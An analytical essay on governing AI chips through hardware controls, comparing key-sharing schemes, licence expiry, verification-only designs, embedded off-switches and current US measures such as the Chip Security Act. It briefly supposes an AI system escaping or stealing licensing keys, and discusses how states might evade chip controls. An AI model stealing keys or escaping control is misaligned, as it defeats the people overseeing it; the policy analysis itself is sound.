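A state should want a small *k* if it mainly fears losing its data centres, and a large *k* if it mainly fears a rival's secret training run.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running. Here *k* is 1, so the chip would stop only if every issuer refused. But any issuer could license its own hidden chips. To reassure its rivals that some missing chips were unusable, a state would need proof that neither it nor any other issuer had licensed them.

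### When holders fall together

The figures in the table assume that captures are independent. If they aren't, the arrangement can be much less safe than the figures suggest. Three of the five holders might belong to one alliance, share intelligence and rely on the same protector. If three signatures are needed and capturing one of these allies means capturing all three, the chance of a forced shutdown rises from 0.0086 to 0.1, as does the chance of a forbidden run. Under the original assumptions, going from five holders to nine and requiring five signatures would reduce both chances to about 0.0009. If the four new holders joined the same alliance, both chances would still be 0.1.

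Crises can have a similar effect on holders with no ties to each other. Suppose one year in ten brings a war or a reported AI escape, and each holder's chance of capture in such a year is 50 per cent. In calm years it is 5.6 per cent, so the average is still 10 per cent. With three of five signatures required, the chance of a forced shutdown is 0.051 a year, six times the figure in the table. Nearly all of that risk falls in the crisis years, when people may most depend on their chips.

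If the key holders' equipment shared a weakness, their keys could also be compromised together. For example, an AI system that stole one key could use the same method to steal the others. Rival states are more likely than allies to use different equipment and to refuse each other's requests, so rivalry among key holders is useful, even though it makes agreement harder.

### Unanimous approvers or a majority

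The key holders could choose to work together against another state, even if no attacker has captured any of them. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, each of a small group of approvers can veto changes to the rules, so no coalition could impose a new restriction on an approver that objected.

Because each approver could block a rule, the one least worried about AI would decide how strict the rules could become. Adding approvers would make abuse harder, but it would also raise the chance that one of them blocks a necessary rule. Negotiations would take longer too, which matters if the technology is changing every few months.

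The alternative is a vote, in which a rule needs *k* of *n* votes and some states have more votes than others. Aarne and Petrie think that even a large multinational company might have enough leverage to obtain a vote. A state can block a rule alone only if it has at least *n* − *k* + 1 votes. Aarne and Petrie give the figure as *n* − *k*, which is one too few. If a rule needs seven of ten votes and one state has three, the other voters still have the seven needed to pass it.

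If a state lacked the votes to block a rule, the others might slow a type of chip or model that it uses far more than they do, either because of a political dispute or to make it share its technology. The rule could look neutral because it would apply to that chip or model everywhere. Aarne and Petrie see no clear way to guarantee neutral rules. They expect major states to insist on enough votes for a veto, which would turn the voting system back into a system of approvers.

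Majority rule would let other states restrain a leading state that would veto any limit on itself, which is an advantage for anyone worried about concentrated power. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might accept majority rule if they were unsure which of them would be restrained. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power today, so it can hardly doubt that it would be the one. It would probably demand a veto, and China would then have good reason to demand one too.

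### Expiry as a threat

Each version of the rules expires so that owners cannot keep using it after an update. Aarne and Petrie consider a gentler method, in which owners would prove which version they were running and other states would punish those who fell behind. But if a device can return to an earlier version, its owner can install the new rules, prove it, and then reinstall the old ones. If it can't, a state can delay its own update until everyone else has updated, and then be the only one still able to break the new rules.

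Expiry solves both problems but gives negotiators a deadline. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first versions might last only a month, so that engineers could fix faults quickly, and that later versions could last longer. If each new version needed unanimous approval, one approver's refusal would cause every chip to lock or fall back on its baseline ruleset when the current version expired.

An approver could exploit this. Ten days before the deadline, for example, it could refuse to sign unless the others lifted a tariff. Normally its own chips would expire too. Aarne and Petrie worry most about an approver that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, because it could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's chips while its own kept working.

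Their main remedy is to make keeping the current rules easier than changing them. All approvers would still have to sign a new version, but a majority, or even one of them, could extend the old one. If each of five approvers independently had a 10 per cent chance of being captured, requiring three signatures for an extension instead of five would cut the chance of a forced lockdown from 41 per cent to 0.86 per cent. An attacker would still have to capture all five to impose a new rule.

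However, extensions create an opportunity to cheat. Suppose all five approvers sign stricter rules after a dangerous discovery. If one signature can extend the old rules, one state could secretly sign an extension and keep running some of its data centres under them. The chips there could not detect that a newer version existed. Requiring a majority for extensions would make this harder, but with only three approvers, two could then refuse extensions unless the third met their demands.

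Aarne and Petrie suggest two further defences. Chips could prove which version they were running, although a state could still claim to have lost the chips it was hiding. Each approver could also keep its signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbered every signature and would not sign two conflicting versions. They leave its details to future research. Until somebody builds it, states will have to choose whether to make cheating or extortion easier.

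### States without a seat

Most countries would hold no key. They could still gain a good deal from an agreement between the major powers, since a war or an AI catastrophe would spread beyond the states that caused it. But they would get this benefit whether or not they cooperated.

Aarne and Petrie recognise that small states may therefore have little reason to join, and suggest that a bloc of them could act as one approver. This would give them a veto over new rules. But if 100 countries shared the key, each would have to win over the bloc before it could use the veto. A major power might also find it easier to buy the support of enough members than to persuade another major power.

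A seat for the bloc would not necessarily protect a single member from losing its operating licences. Being able to choose who licensed its chips would help a small state more. Ukraine's position over Starshield was weak partly because, as Cook notes, it had no real alternative. If a licence needed only one approver's signature, a country that Washington refused could turn to Beijing, Brussels or its own bloc, and its chips would stop only if all of them refused. Requiring every approver to sign would instead let each one put pressure on the country.

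Even with a choice of approvers, the country would still depend on them. Beijing might ask for a port or a UN vote in return for its signature, and the approvers could agree not to undercut one another. Each approver would also have to accept that its rivals could license chips in countries it wanted to restrain, which is a large concession for a government that sees the licences as a way to control exports.

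Some smaller states could bargain for a key. The Netherlands is home to ASML and Taiwan to TSMC, so both could demand one before helping to produce the controlled chips. A country that only buys chips has less to offer, and its best chance to negotiate is before it installs them.

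## Verification, fixed rules and shutdown: how the design changes the risk

A key gives its holder only the powers that the chip's design allows. Suppose a government holds every key and wants to stop a foreign laboratory that competes with a company it favours. The laboratory has broken no law, and its 50,000 chips are in a country where the government has no police. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists suppressing commercial competitors among the possible misuses of hardware controls. How easily the government could stop the laboratory depends on the chips' design.

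### Proof without force

If the chips have verification-only controls, the government can ask the laboratory to prove that it has trained no model with more than, say, 10²⁵ operations. The laboratory can refuse, and its chips will keep running. Petrie and colleagues conclude that such controls would give states no new coercive power.

Refusing the test may still hurt the laboratory. Baker, Kulp and colleagues note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, that inspectors could presume that anyone who refuses to cooperate is cheating, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. The laboratory could then lose its next shipment of chips whether it failed the test or refused to take it.

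The government could have blocked that shipment anyway, but proofs make it easier to punish one user and spare the rest. Baker and colleagues point out that US export controls cover more than a dozen countries and affect harmless uses as well as the military ones that worry the US government. With proofs of use, a government could cut off the laboratory but let its own exporters keep selling to the laboratory's neighbours, so the exporters would have less reason to object. Proofs can also protect the laboratory, because the government will struggle to accuse it of a secret training run if signed records account for everything its chips did. The claim that verification adds no coercive power is therefore true only of direct power over chips, since proofs could help a government target the powers it already has.

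A more serious worry is that a chip sold with verification-only controls may later gain other kinds. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes firmware that would add an operating licence to chips already sold. His sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week. He estimates that engineers could build a prototype in three months and a sturdier version in six. Once an owner had installed the firmware, a counter that only goes up would stop the chip from accepting an older version.

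The owner might decline the update, but Petrie suggests that a government could require it by law or make it a condition of easy access to future chips. A chipmaker could also make it a condition of the warranty.

This danger has sources other than verification. Public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100 already has the main security features Petrie's design needs, so a government and a chipmaker could perhaps turn ordinary chips into licensed ones. Verification adds to the danger mainly if it brings compulsory updates. A chip that locks when its firmware expires already has an off-switch, even if every firmware version so far has only produced proofs. A chip that must prove its location in order to work, as *The Closing Window* recommends, also has one.

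Voluntary updates would make owners safer, though a chip with a security flaw might then never receive the repair. Another solution is to verify with a separate device that only copies data. Baker and colleagues describe network taps that would record a random sample of the data passing between chips. New instructions could be enough to make a flexHEG block the data that passes through it, but a tap of this kind has no means of blocking data. The owner could also keep the taps off the internet so that a foreign government couldn't send commands to many of them at once. But because taps observe the chips from outside, inspectors would have to infer what the chips were doing, which leaves more room for deception.

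### Rules that apply to everyone

Under ruleset enforcement, the government can't name the laboratory and switch it off. But if it writes the rules alone, it can choose a rule that targets the laboratory without naming it. Suppose the laboratory is about to start a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the favoured company finished one of that size last month. A cap of 2 × 10²⁶ would apply to everyone but would immediately stop only the laboratory.

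This would have drawbacks for the government. Anyone could read the cap if the firmware were public, and the favoured company couldn't train its next large model either. The laboratory might also evade the cap by training several smaller models, each below the limit, and sending each question to whichever model handles it best. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model but acknowledge that the chips couldn't easily detect it. To prevent this, the government would need a broader rule, which would stop more harmless work and provoke more opposition.

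Enforced rules can also reduce some kinds of government power. A smuggled chip would still block forbidden work, so Aarne and Petrie think a mature system might let most AI computing power go largely untracked. Small owners might then avoid the registries that would help a government seize their chips. Inspectors would still have to check some chips for tampering.

#### When only one side breaks free

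Enforced rules are attractive mainly because they bind powerful states, provided those states can't change the rules alone. But suppose two rival blocs agree that no one may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that both must sign any change. If one bloc secretly finds a way to remove the restriction from its own chips, the other remains bound because it can't lift the cap without its rival's signature.

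How much this matters depends on how many chips the cheat can free. If its engineers have to open each device by hand, progress will be slow and the other bloc may notice. If they can exploit a flaw in the firmware, they could free a very large number of chips almost at once. Suppose the cheat frees chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In a week they would perform 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about a quarter of the cap. If the other bloc discovered the cheating then but needed six months to free its own chips, the cheat could perform another 6 × 10²⁶ operations in that time.

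The record of security hardware gives some reason to worry. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module in 2020, despite its high security certification. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the technologies that Intel and AMD use to protect data and check that a device is genuine. Engineers can repair some firmware flaws with an update, but a flaw in the circuits usually lasts as long as the chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

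The blocs could limit the damage by using binding commitments that expire instead of permanent rules. With terms of three months, neither bloc would stay bound for longer than that after the other cheated. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the parties promise to renew well before each term ends, so that a missing renewal serves as a warning. The blocs could also take turns committing their chips in batches, so that neither has to bind all its chips before the other has bound any. Shorter terms would make it easier to escape a broken agreement, but also easier to leave one that is working.

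### Why proofs may hold better than rules

An agreement based on verification leaves both sides free to respond. If one bloc trains a forbidden model, the other can start training its own as soon as it finds out. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think a verification agreement would probably be more stable than one based on enforced rules, as long as verification is enough to deal with the risks that led to the agreement.

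In one model of two blocs, using its standard figures, a state cheats only if it expects at least a 74 per cent chance of winning the race that follows. Suppose, using invented figures, that a week's head start raises its chance from 50 to 55 per cent, and a six-month head start raises it to 80 per cent. The state would then keep to a verification agreement that exposed cheating within a week, but it would break an enforced agreement if it found a flaw that let it cheat while its rival stayed bound for six months.

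The freedom to respond also makes a collapse more dangerous. All the chips covered by a verification agreement can still do forbidden work, so if the agreement failed, both sides could immediately start using training methods they had ruled out as unsafe. Aarne and Petrie point out that this danger may make a collapse less likely. If a sudden collapse raised P(doom), the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, from 0.1 to 0.2, a state would need an 83 per cent chance of winning before it cheated. People with no say in either bloc's decisions might prefer an agreement that fails slightly more often but less disastrously.

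The comparison leaves out that enforced rules protect better than verification against a change of government. The government that signs an agreement may lose power to one that cares much more about winning. If the new government valued winning the race 2.5 times as much as the agreement, and P(doom) were 0.1, it would rather race whenever its chance of winning was above 44 per cent, so it would give up the agreement even without a head start. It could start racing the same day under a verification agreement, but under enforced rules it would first have to find a flaw in its chips or build new ones without the controls. Enforced rules still protect less well against a secret flaw.

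#### If a few hours were enough

Aarne and Petrie describe one case in which enforced rules would be more stable. If a state could gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules on a large scale for a short time, its rivals' freedom to respond would do them little good. With verification in nearly real time, the state would have to gain that advantage within hours. In April 2025, they did not think this scenario particularly plausible.

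It still seems unlikely that a state could secretly train a decisive model so quickly. The five leading developers used the equivalent of about 6 million H100s at the end of 2025. Together, these chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 hours at the speed assumed above, but they belong to competing companies and are spread over many data centres.

Using an existing model could be much faster than training a new one. A state could take chips away from ordinary customers and have thousands of copies of a model attack another country's computer networks. Verification might reveal the change of use, but only during the attack. The exception therefore depends on how much harm an existing model could do in a few hours, and it becomes more plausible as models improve. A cap on training would not help, so the rules would have to restrict how states use their strongest models, and the chips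 would have to detect an attack. That is difficult because a network's owner can use the same search for weaknesses to repair them.

### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

With operating licences, the government no longer needs a rule that happens to fit the laboratory in order to stop its 50,000 chips. It can decline to sign new licences, and the chips stop when their current ones run out. The laboratory can then try to persuade the government to sign or break the mechanism.

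*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, also by Petrie, proposes a design that would make the mechanism very hard to break. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, scattered among the circuits that do the computing. Each block would handle a simple but essential task, such as adding numbers or routing data, and would stop unless it had recently received permission to continue.

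To get permission, a block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to whoever authorises the chip. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key hardwired into the circuit, then increases its allowance of operations. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops working. The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip loses power.

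A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100. An attacker would have to get past thousands of them without damaging the circuits alongside. An attacker with a 99.9 per cent chance of getting past each block would have about a 0.005 per cent chance of getting past all 10,000. That figure assumes that success at one block doesn't help with the next, but a single design flaw could let an attacker past every block with the same design. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* therefore recommends mixing several designs on each chip, including some that use no cryptography.

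#### A lock that also keeps victims in

Petrie's more ambitious aim is for the blocks to withstand open attack by a state that possesses the chips. The laboratory's own government would be in this position if it tried to rescue the laboratory from an unfair refusal. The chip cannot distinguish this case from theft, so stronger protection against theft also makes it harder to escape abuse of the controls.

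Weaker designs leave owners some ways to avoid a shutdown. Under the firmware scheme, an owner could save up licences and keep running for months after the government stopped issuing them. Petrie treats this as an attack and suggests that regulators demand proof that an owner has used its old licences before they issue more. The same stockpile would be a useful reserve for a laboratory at risk of unfair treatment. Embedded blocks would make such a reserve fragile, because each licence must match a fresh random number and a power cut wipes out any unused allowance.

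The permanent key also makes it harder to change who licenses the chips. A firmware update can replace the authoriser's public key, so a chipmaker could transfer the licensing of existing chips to a new body. With embedded blocks, the old authoriser would have to hand over its private key, and nobody could be sure that it hadn't kept a copy. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* leaves open how the authoriser should make its decisions, but if the key is permanent, the chip's buyers have to settle that question before manufacture, for the chip's whole life.

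Weak protection would still be a poor defence against abuse. Breaking into thousands of chips takes expensive equipment and rare skills, which a large state can obtain and a small laboratory usually can't. If the chips were only fairly hard to break, powerful actors might escape the controls while everyone else remained bound by them. One side would also be more likely to secretly escape rules meant for both. It would be better to make the chips hard to break and give the key holder less power over them.

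Some recent research is moving towards finer control instead. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes controls on a chip's use of memory that would slow AI work by degrees, with little effect on the rest of the system. A regulator could use them to slow a dangerous model without shutting down a data centre. The hostile government could use them to slow the laboratory's AI just enough to keep it behind the favoured company's, while the laboratory's other software ran normally.

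### Limiting what the key holder can do

One way to restrain the key holder is to let it see every licence but refuse none. Baker and colleagues suggest that a known set of chips belonging to the inspected country could issue that country's licences, while the foreign government monitored all communication with them. A secret data centre would need licences too, so the foreign government would learn of it. That government could not refuse a licence to a laboratory in the inspected country, though the laboratory's own government still could. An attacker who destroyed the licensing chips could leave the country without licences, so it would need backups in very secure places.

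A region lock protects a single user only if the approved server can't identify the chip contacting it. Otherwise, the government could have the nearest server refuse to answer the laboratory's chips. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose that chips contact the server anonymously. The government would then have to cut off the laboratory's neighbours as well, which might include a hospital or a friendly company. But the server's owner could refuse to answer any chip that did not identify itself, and a laboratory in a remote place might have few neighbours to protect it. Anonymity would also prevent the server from singling out a stolen chip in an approved region.

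#### Guaranteed permissions

A baseline ruleset would guarantee some computation even after a licence expired. In one version, a chip would allow any work if it could confirm it was in a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights, because no authority could then censor small models everywhere. The laboratory could keep 50,000 chips running in many separate clusters, but it couldn't combine them to train a leading model.

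Nobody could reliably force owners to update the baseline, because a baseline that an authority could rewrite would guarantee nothing. A loophole would therefore last as long as the chips. Better algorithms could also make small clusters more dangerous than the designers expected. They would have to choose between a generous baseline that might become unsafe and a strict one that protected very little.

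The baseline could also include specific models that an authority had permanently approved. The laboratory could then keep serving customers with its approved models, though it couldn't train new ones. This would remove much of the key holder's power over hospitals, banks and other users, which mostly need to run existing models. Petrie and colleagues suggest that most chips meant for running models might eventually operate without a licence, and that owners might apply for one only to develop something new.

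Permanent approval is dangerous because people may discover what a model can do only long after its release. If an approved model turned out to be able to help design a biological weapon, no one could withdraw permission from the chips that ran it. States might also approve their own models to escape a shared rule. An authority that wanted to avoid both dangers would approve few models, so most users would still depend on licences.

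#### Rules that can only loosen

Another limit is to let the rules become more permissive but never stricter. Chipmakers could come close to this by letting owners choose which updates to install, since owners would accept only those that gave them more freedom. If the chips started with verification-only controls, owner control over updates would prevent anyone from adding an off-switch later without the owner's consent.

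A ratchet is safest for owners when the first rules are loose, but most useful for preventing disasters when they are strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine that after a serious AI incident, governments might forbid all work above a moderate amount of compute, then add exceptions for work that proved safe. Most existing chips would not have these restrictions at first. The new chips might go first into data centres that ran only approved models and, after a pause in frontier research, into research centres too.

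Under a strict ratchet, the hostile government couldn't take away anything that the laboratory's chips already allowed. But if it wrote the exceptions, it could approve the favoured company's next training method and delay approval of the laboratory's. The ratchet therefore prevents this kind of punishment but still allows favouritism. It also prevents regulators from tightening a rule after a new discovery, and if updates are voluntary, regulators can't force owners to repair security flaws.

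#### All chips or none

The simplest way to protect one laboratory is to make it impossible to shut down its chips without shutting down other laboratories' too. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the decentralised record-keeping system Ethereum, proposes this for industrial AI hardware in *d/acc* (2025). To keep running, the chips would need weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one without military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the signers would have no practical way to authorise some chips and leave out others.

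A shutdown built into the hardware would be used to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI became critically dangerous. Buterin considers armed forces the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and he worries that governments would exempt their own from ordinary safety laws. The hardware shutdown would make such exemptions difficult. He also prefers limits that apply equally to everyone over export controls, which restrict one side on the assumption that the other can be trusted. He expects the inconvenience of going online every week to discourage governments from extending the scheme to home computers.

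Even if the hostile government alone signed for all the chips, it couldn't stop the laboratory without also stopping the favoured company and its own data centres. That is strong protection as long as the government depends on the same chips as everyone else. A government with a large stock of older chips, or one that had secretly broken the lock on its own chips, could shut down the rest of the world and lose much less. Requiring three signatures also lets an attacker force a shutdown by capturing any one signer. If each signer independently has a 10 per cent chance of being captured, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one will be.

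All-or-none authorisation also can't deal with individual offenders. A thief or a secret data centre could use the same weekly signatures as everyone else, so the scheme would do nothing about missing chips. Regulators who found one reckless laboratory would have to rely on the police in its country or shut down every covered chip in the world. Buterin calls the scheme a stopgap, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

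#### Choosing between an innocent laboratory and a secret one

The table compares what the hostile government could do to the laboratory with what it could do about a secret data centre breaking an agreement. The comparison assumes that the data centre uses chips with working controls.

| Design | Power over the laboratory through its chips | Power over the secret site through its chips |
|---|---|---|
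| Verification only | None | None |
| Enforced rules | Can stop new models with a rule that fits | Can stop forbidden work |
| Operating licences | Can stop everything | Can stop everything |
| Licences it sees but can't refuse | None | None, but it sees the licences issued |
| Anonymous region lock | Can stop it only with its neighbours | Can stop it outside approved regions |
| Licences with a baseline and approved models | Can stop new models but not approved ones | Can stop large unapproved work |
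| Rules that only loosen | Can withhold new permissions | Can stop work not yet permitted |
| All or none | Can stop it only with everyone else | Can stop it only with everyone else |

Ordinary licences give the most control over the secret site but protect the laboratory least. Licences that the government can see but not refuse are a better compromise if states can act on what they see. If a secret site could do irreversible harm before anyone reached it, only a control that could stop it remotely would be enough.

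Some of the limits would work better together. The greatest drawback of an all-or-none shutdown is that it would stop hospitals and banks as well as dangerous research. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might apply a veto to chips used for research and development, while chips that run existing services followed a baseline ruleset. Combined with Buterin's scheme, this would let a shutdown stop research in every laboratory at once while approved models kept running. The hostile government would then have to give up its favoured company's research to stop the rival laboratory's. But if it also controlled the list of approved models, it could still seriously damage the rival laboratory by leaving its models off. The laboratory would then lose its customers as well as its research in a general shutdown.

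## Which controls are being built first and whom they bind

The controls now reaching customers let the US government see where chips are. A bill that would let someone stop the chips may follow in 2027. None of the measures that Nvidia or the US Congress advanced in 2026 includes a shared key, a guaranteed baseline or an all-or-none shutdown.

### Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips, must use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. These companies use it to prove the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls. The tool assesses location from data that the servers report and from delays in communication, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers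 to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. If each counted as one H100, they would make up about half a per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

Nvidia does not describe any feature of the tool that could stop a chip. The company can still pressure a customer that refuses to use the tool, because the customer will want more chips. Providers in Southeast Asia already had to join the programme to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relays a Bloomberg report from early November.

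Nvidia used to resist this kind of tracking. ActuIA's *Foster Bill* recounts that when a member of Congress proposed it, the company replied that it could not track its products after sale. In 2025 its chief security officer defended features for finding a lost phone because the owner can choose not to use them, but a Malaysian neocloud that wants Nvidia's chips can no longer opt out of tracking.

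### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require this kind of tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, a week after an indictment accused a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)).

Congressional leaders have since agreed to add it and two other bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the leaders needed on 3 December, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell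 Chip Sales to China*. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the combined text.

The details here come from the version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered to the House defence bill in June. The final text may differ. Under the June version, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips that companies export. It could choose among four kinds:

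- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, or another that the department considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
- a timed exchange of messages between the chip and a trusted server
- any other mechanism that shows with significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted the chip

Only the timed exchange necessarily involves the chip. The department could satisfy the law largely with inspectors and paperwork, but those checks are easier to fool. Defendants in one smuggling case allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels, according to the Washington Examiner's editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act*. An inspector who counted boxes and read labels might have missed the fraud, but a dummy server could not have signed a reply with a real chip's key.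 Rehman (2026) adds in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so an owner could have time to move incriminating equipment.

The table shows the latest dates for the main steps if the bill became law on 31 December 2026.

| Step | Deadline in the June version | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on suitable mechanisms | 210 days | July 2027 |
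| Proposed rules | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rules, with mechanisms required for exports | 1 year | December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Last date to require mechanisms from that assessment | 2 years after the assessment | December 2030 |

The department would repeat the assessment each year for three more years, so it could still be imposing new requirements in 2033.

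The bill has weakened as it has moved through Congress. As Rehman notes, the 2025 version gave the department 180 days, not a year, to require the first mechanisms, and obliged it to adopt any stronger ones it judged appropriate. The committee's March 2026 version made adopting the stronger mechanisms optional, but still required the department to make companies report failed location checks. Under the June version, the department can choose whether to require those reports.

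#### Can the tracking work?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements but never put this in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the MIT Technology Review interview in which he gave this account.

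The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit that supports the bill, points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips. Trade associations want the technology validated at global scale before the law takes effect. The Center replies that nobody can test it at that scale without deploying it.

The industry's objection is much weaker now that Nvidia requires a similar tool. But covering 100,000 chips doesn't show that the tool can catch someone determined to cheat, because most customers have no reason to try. A smuggler might feed it false data or try to extract a chip's signing key, and Nvidia's announcement gives no results from tests against such attacks.

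### Which measures could stop a chip

Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027. Under the bill, advanced AI chips would need a licence to operate, and the licence would have to be verified before a chip could connect. He had earlier described to Reuters a plan to prevent chips from booting up if they lacked a proper licence under export controls. Foster, who has designed computer chips, said much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed.

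He has not said publicly who would sign the licences, how long they would last or whether they would apply to chips in the United States. These details would determine how much power the issuer had. If a chip needed permission only once, the issuer could stop a stolen chip from starting work but could not later shut down a legitimate buyer's chip. If it had to renew that permission every 90 days, the issuer could threaten the buyer for as long as the chip was in use.

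| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Power over chips already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence | In use, and compulsory for neoclouds outside the US | Locates them |
| Chip Security Act | Agreed for the defence bill, final text unpublished | Locates them, with stronger mechanisms possible later |
| AI Overwatch Act | Agreed for the defence bill, final text unpublished | None, since it blocks new sales |
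| Foster's licences | Planned for 2027 | Could stop them |

The Chip Security Act leaves more room for an off-switch than its supporters suggest when they talk about tracking. Nothing in the June version directs the department to require a kill switch, or a geofence that disables chips outside an approved area, but the text does not clearly forbid the department from requiring one. The later assessments must also consider methods to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, which could include operating licences. A chipmaker would probably challenge such a requirement in court. Buyers would have more protection if the final text plainly prohibited such requirements.

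The mechanisms that treaties most need are the least mature of the 20 that Ansari rated in April 2026, and they could hardly be widespread before the early 2030s. The Commerce Department could still be adding requirements under the Act then, so the US government alone might get the first chance to decide how the more powerful controls work.

### Whether the early controls serve one government

The measures now under way give the US government information about other countries' chips but give those countries nothing comparable. Under the June version, the Commerce Department could keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and could require anyone involved in selling, guarding or distributing the chips to supply that information. The requirements would not apply to chips in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power.

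The department could also set different requirements by region or by company. An American cloud provider in Ireland might only have to vouch for its own chips, while a Malaysian competitor would have to prove where each of its chips was. The department could also add any country it chose to the list of forbidden destinations.

Brian Mast, chairman of the House committee that approved the bill, said of its purpose, "This is about winning the AI Arms Race" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). In July, China's government objected to the plan to put the three bills in the defence bill, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

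It is therefore sound to infer that early controls will serve one government. But location checks add only a little to the power of that government, which can already block exports. They might also spread computing power somewhat, because an exporter that can see where its chips go may be willing to sell to countries it would otherwise refuse. The department's report to Congress must include any recommendations for relaxing export restrictions on chips that carry the mechanisms.

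The early controls also do nothing to limit the concentration of power inside the United States. A chief executive planning to seize state power could do so with chips that the Act doesn't cover.

### What opening the controls to other states would require

Petrie and colleagues sketch a route from export controls to international agreements, and its supporters can point to useful by-products of the Chip Security Act. Rehman argues that a record of exported chips could later help verify a treaty, and proposes making the record compulsory. Another country could also time the chips' replies using its own servers.

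Turning these pieces into a system that rivals could share would require at least six changes:

1. **Include American chips.** A rival would mainly want to see what is in US data centres, and those are the chips that the export record leaves out.
2. **Measure computation as well as location.** A chip can be exactly where its owner says it is and still be training a forbidden model.
3. **Open the hardware to inspection.** If Nvidia or the US government kept copies of the signing keys, it could answer a rival's location checks on behalf of chips that were somewhere else. Other states would have to examine the design, watch how the factory creates keys and take apart a sample of finished chips.
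4. **Change who controls the keys.** This matters most if Foster's licences come first, and would be hardest if they relied on a key built permanently into the circuits.
5. **Put matching controls in Chinese chips.** China would otherwise be giving the United States a view of its imported chips while both sides still worried about the chips it made itself.
6. **Change the law.** Congress would have to let foreign inspectors see commercial records that export law collects for American officials, under an agreement that the next president could not cancel overnight.

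If Congress were willing, it could change the law to cover American chips fairly quickly. The hardware would take much longer. No one could add a tamper-proof enclosure to chips already sold under the first controls, so shared control would have to begin with a new generation of chips. The early measures would provide records, servers and experience, but few of the devices that an agreement needs.

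The US government would also need a reason to give up sole control. Export controls alone can't provide one, because they work by keeping China behind. The US might have a reason if China made enough good chips of its own. Washington could then no longer limit Chinese AI by withholding American chips, and would need China's consent to put controls in Chinese ones. China currently makes far too few chips to force such an agreement, and the MATCH Act is meant to stop it from making enough. A shared fear of AI itself could lead both governments to agree sooner.

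Buyers could improve the chances of shared control by asking for certain terms now. A law could let chip owners inspect the tracking software, require replaceable licensing keys, and make every licensing power expire unless Congress renewed it. These terms would not create shared control, but they would avoid making one government's control permanent.

### Whom the controls fail to bind

**States that make their own chips** can leave out American controls. China is the main example, though it still makes few AI chips. The Chinese company Huawei also allegedly used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. Nvidia's software cannot control chips from either source because Nvidia did not design them.

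The MATCH Act would make this route harder. It would restrict equipment sales by the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give US partners 150 days to align their export rules with American ones. Faisal reports that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. If this worked, fewer countries could escape American controls, and the rest would remain subject to them for longer.

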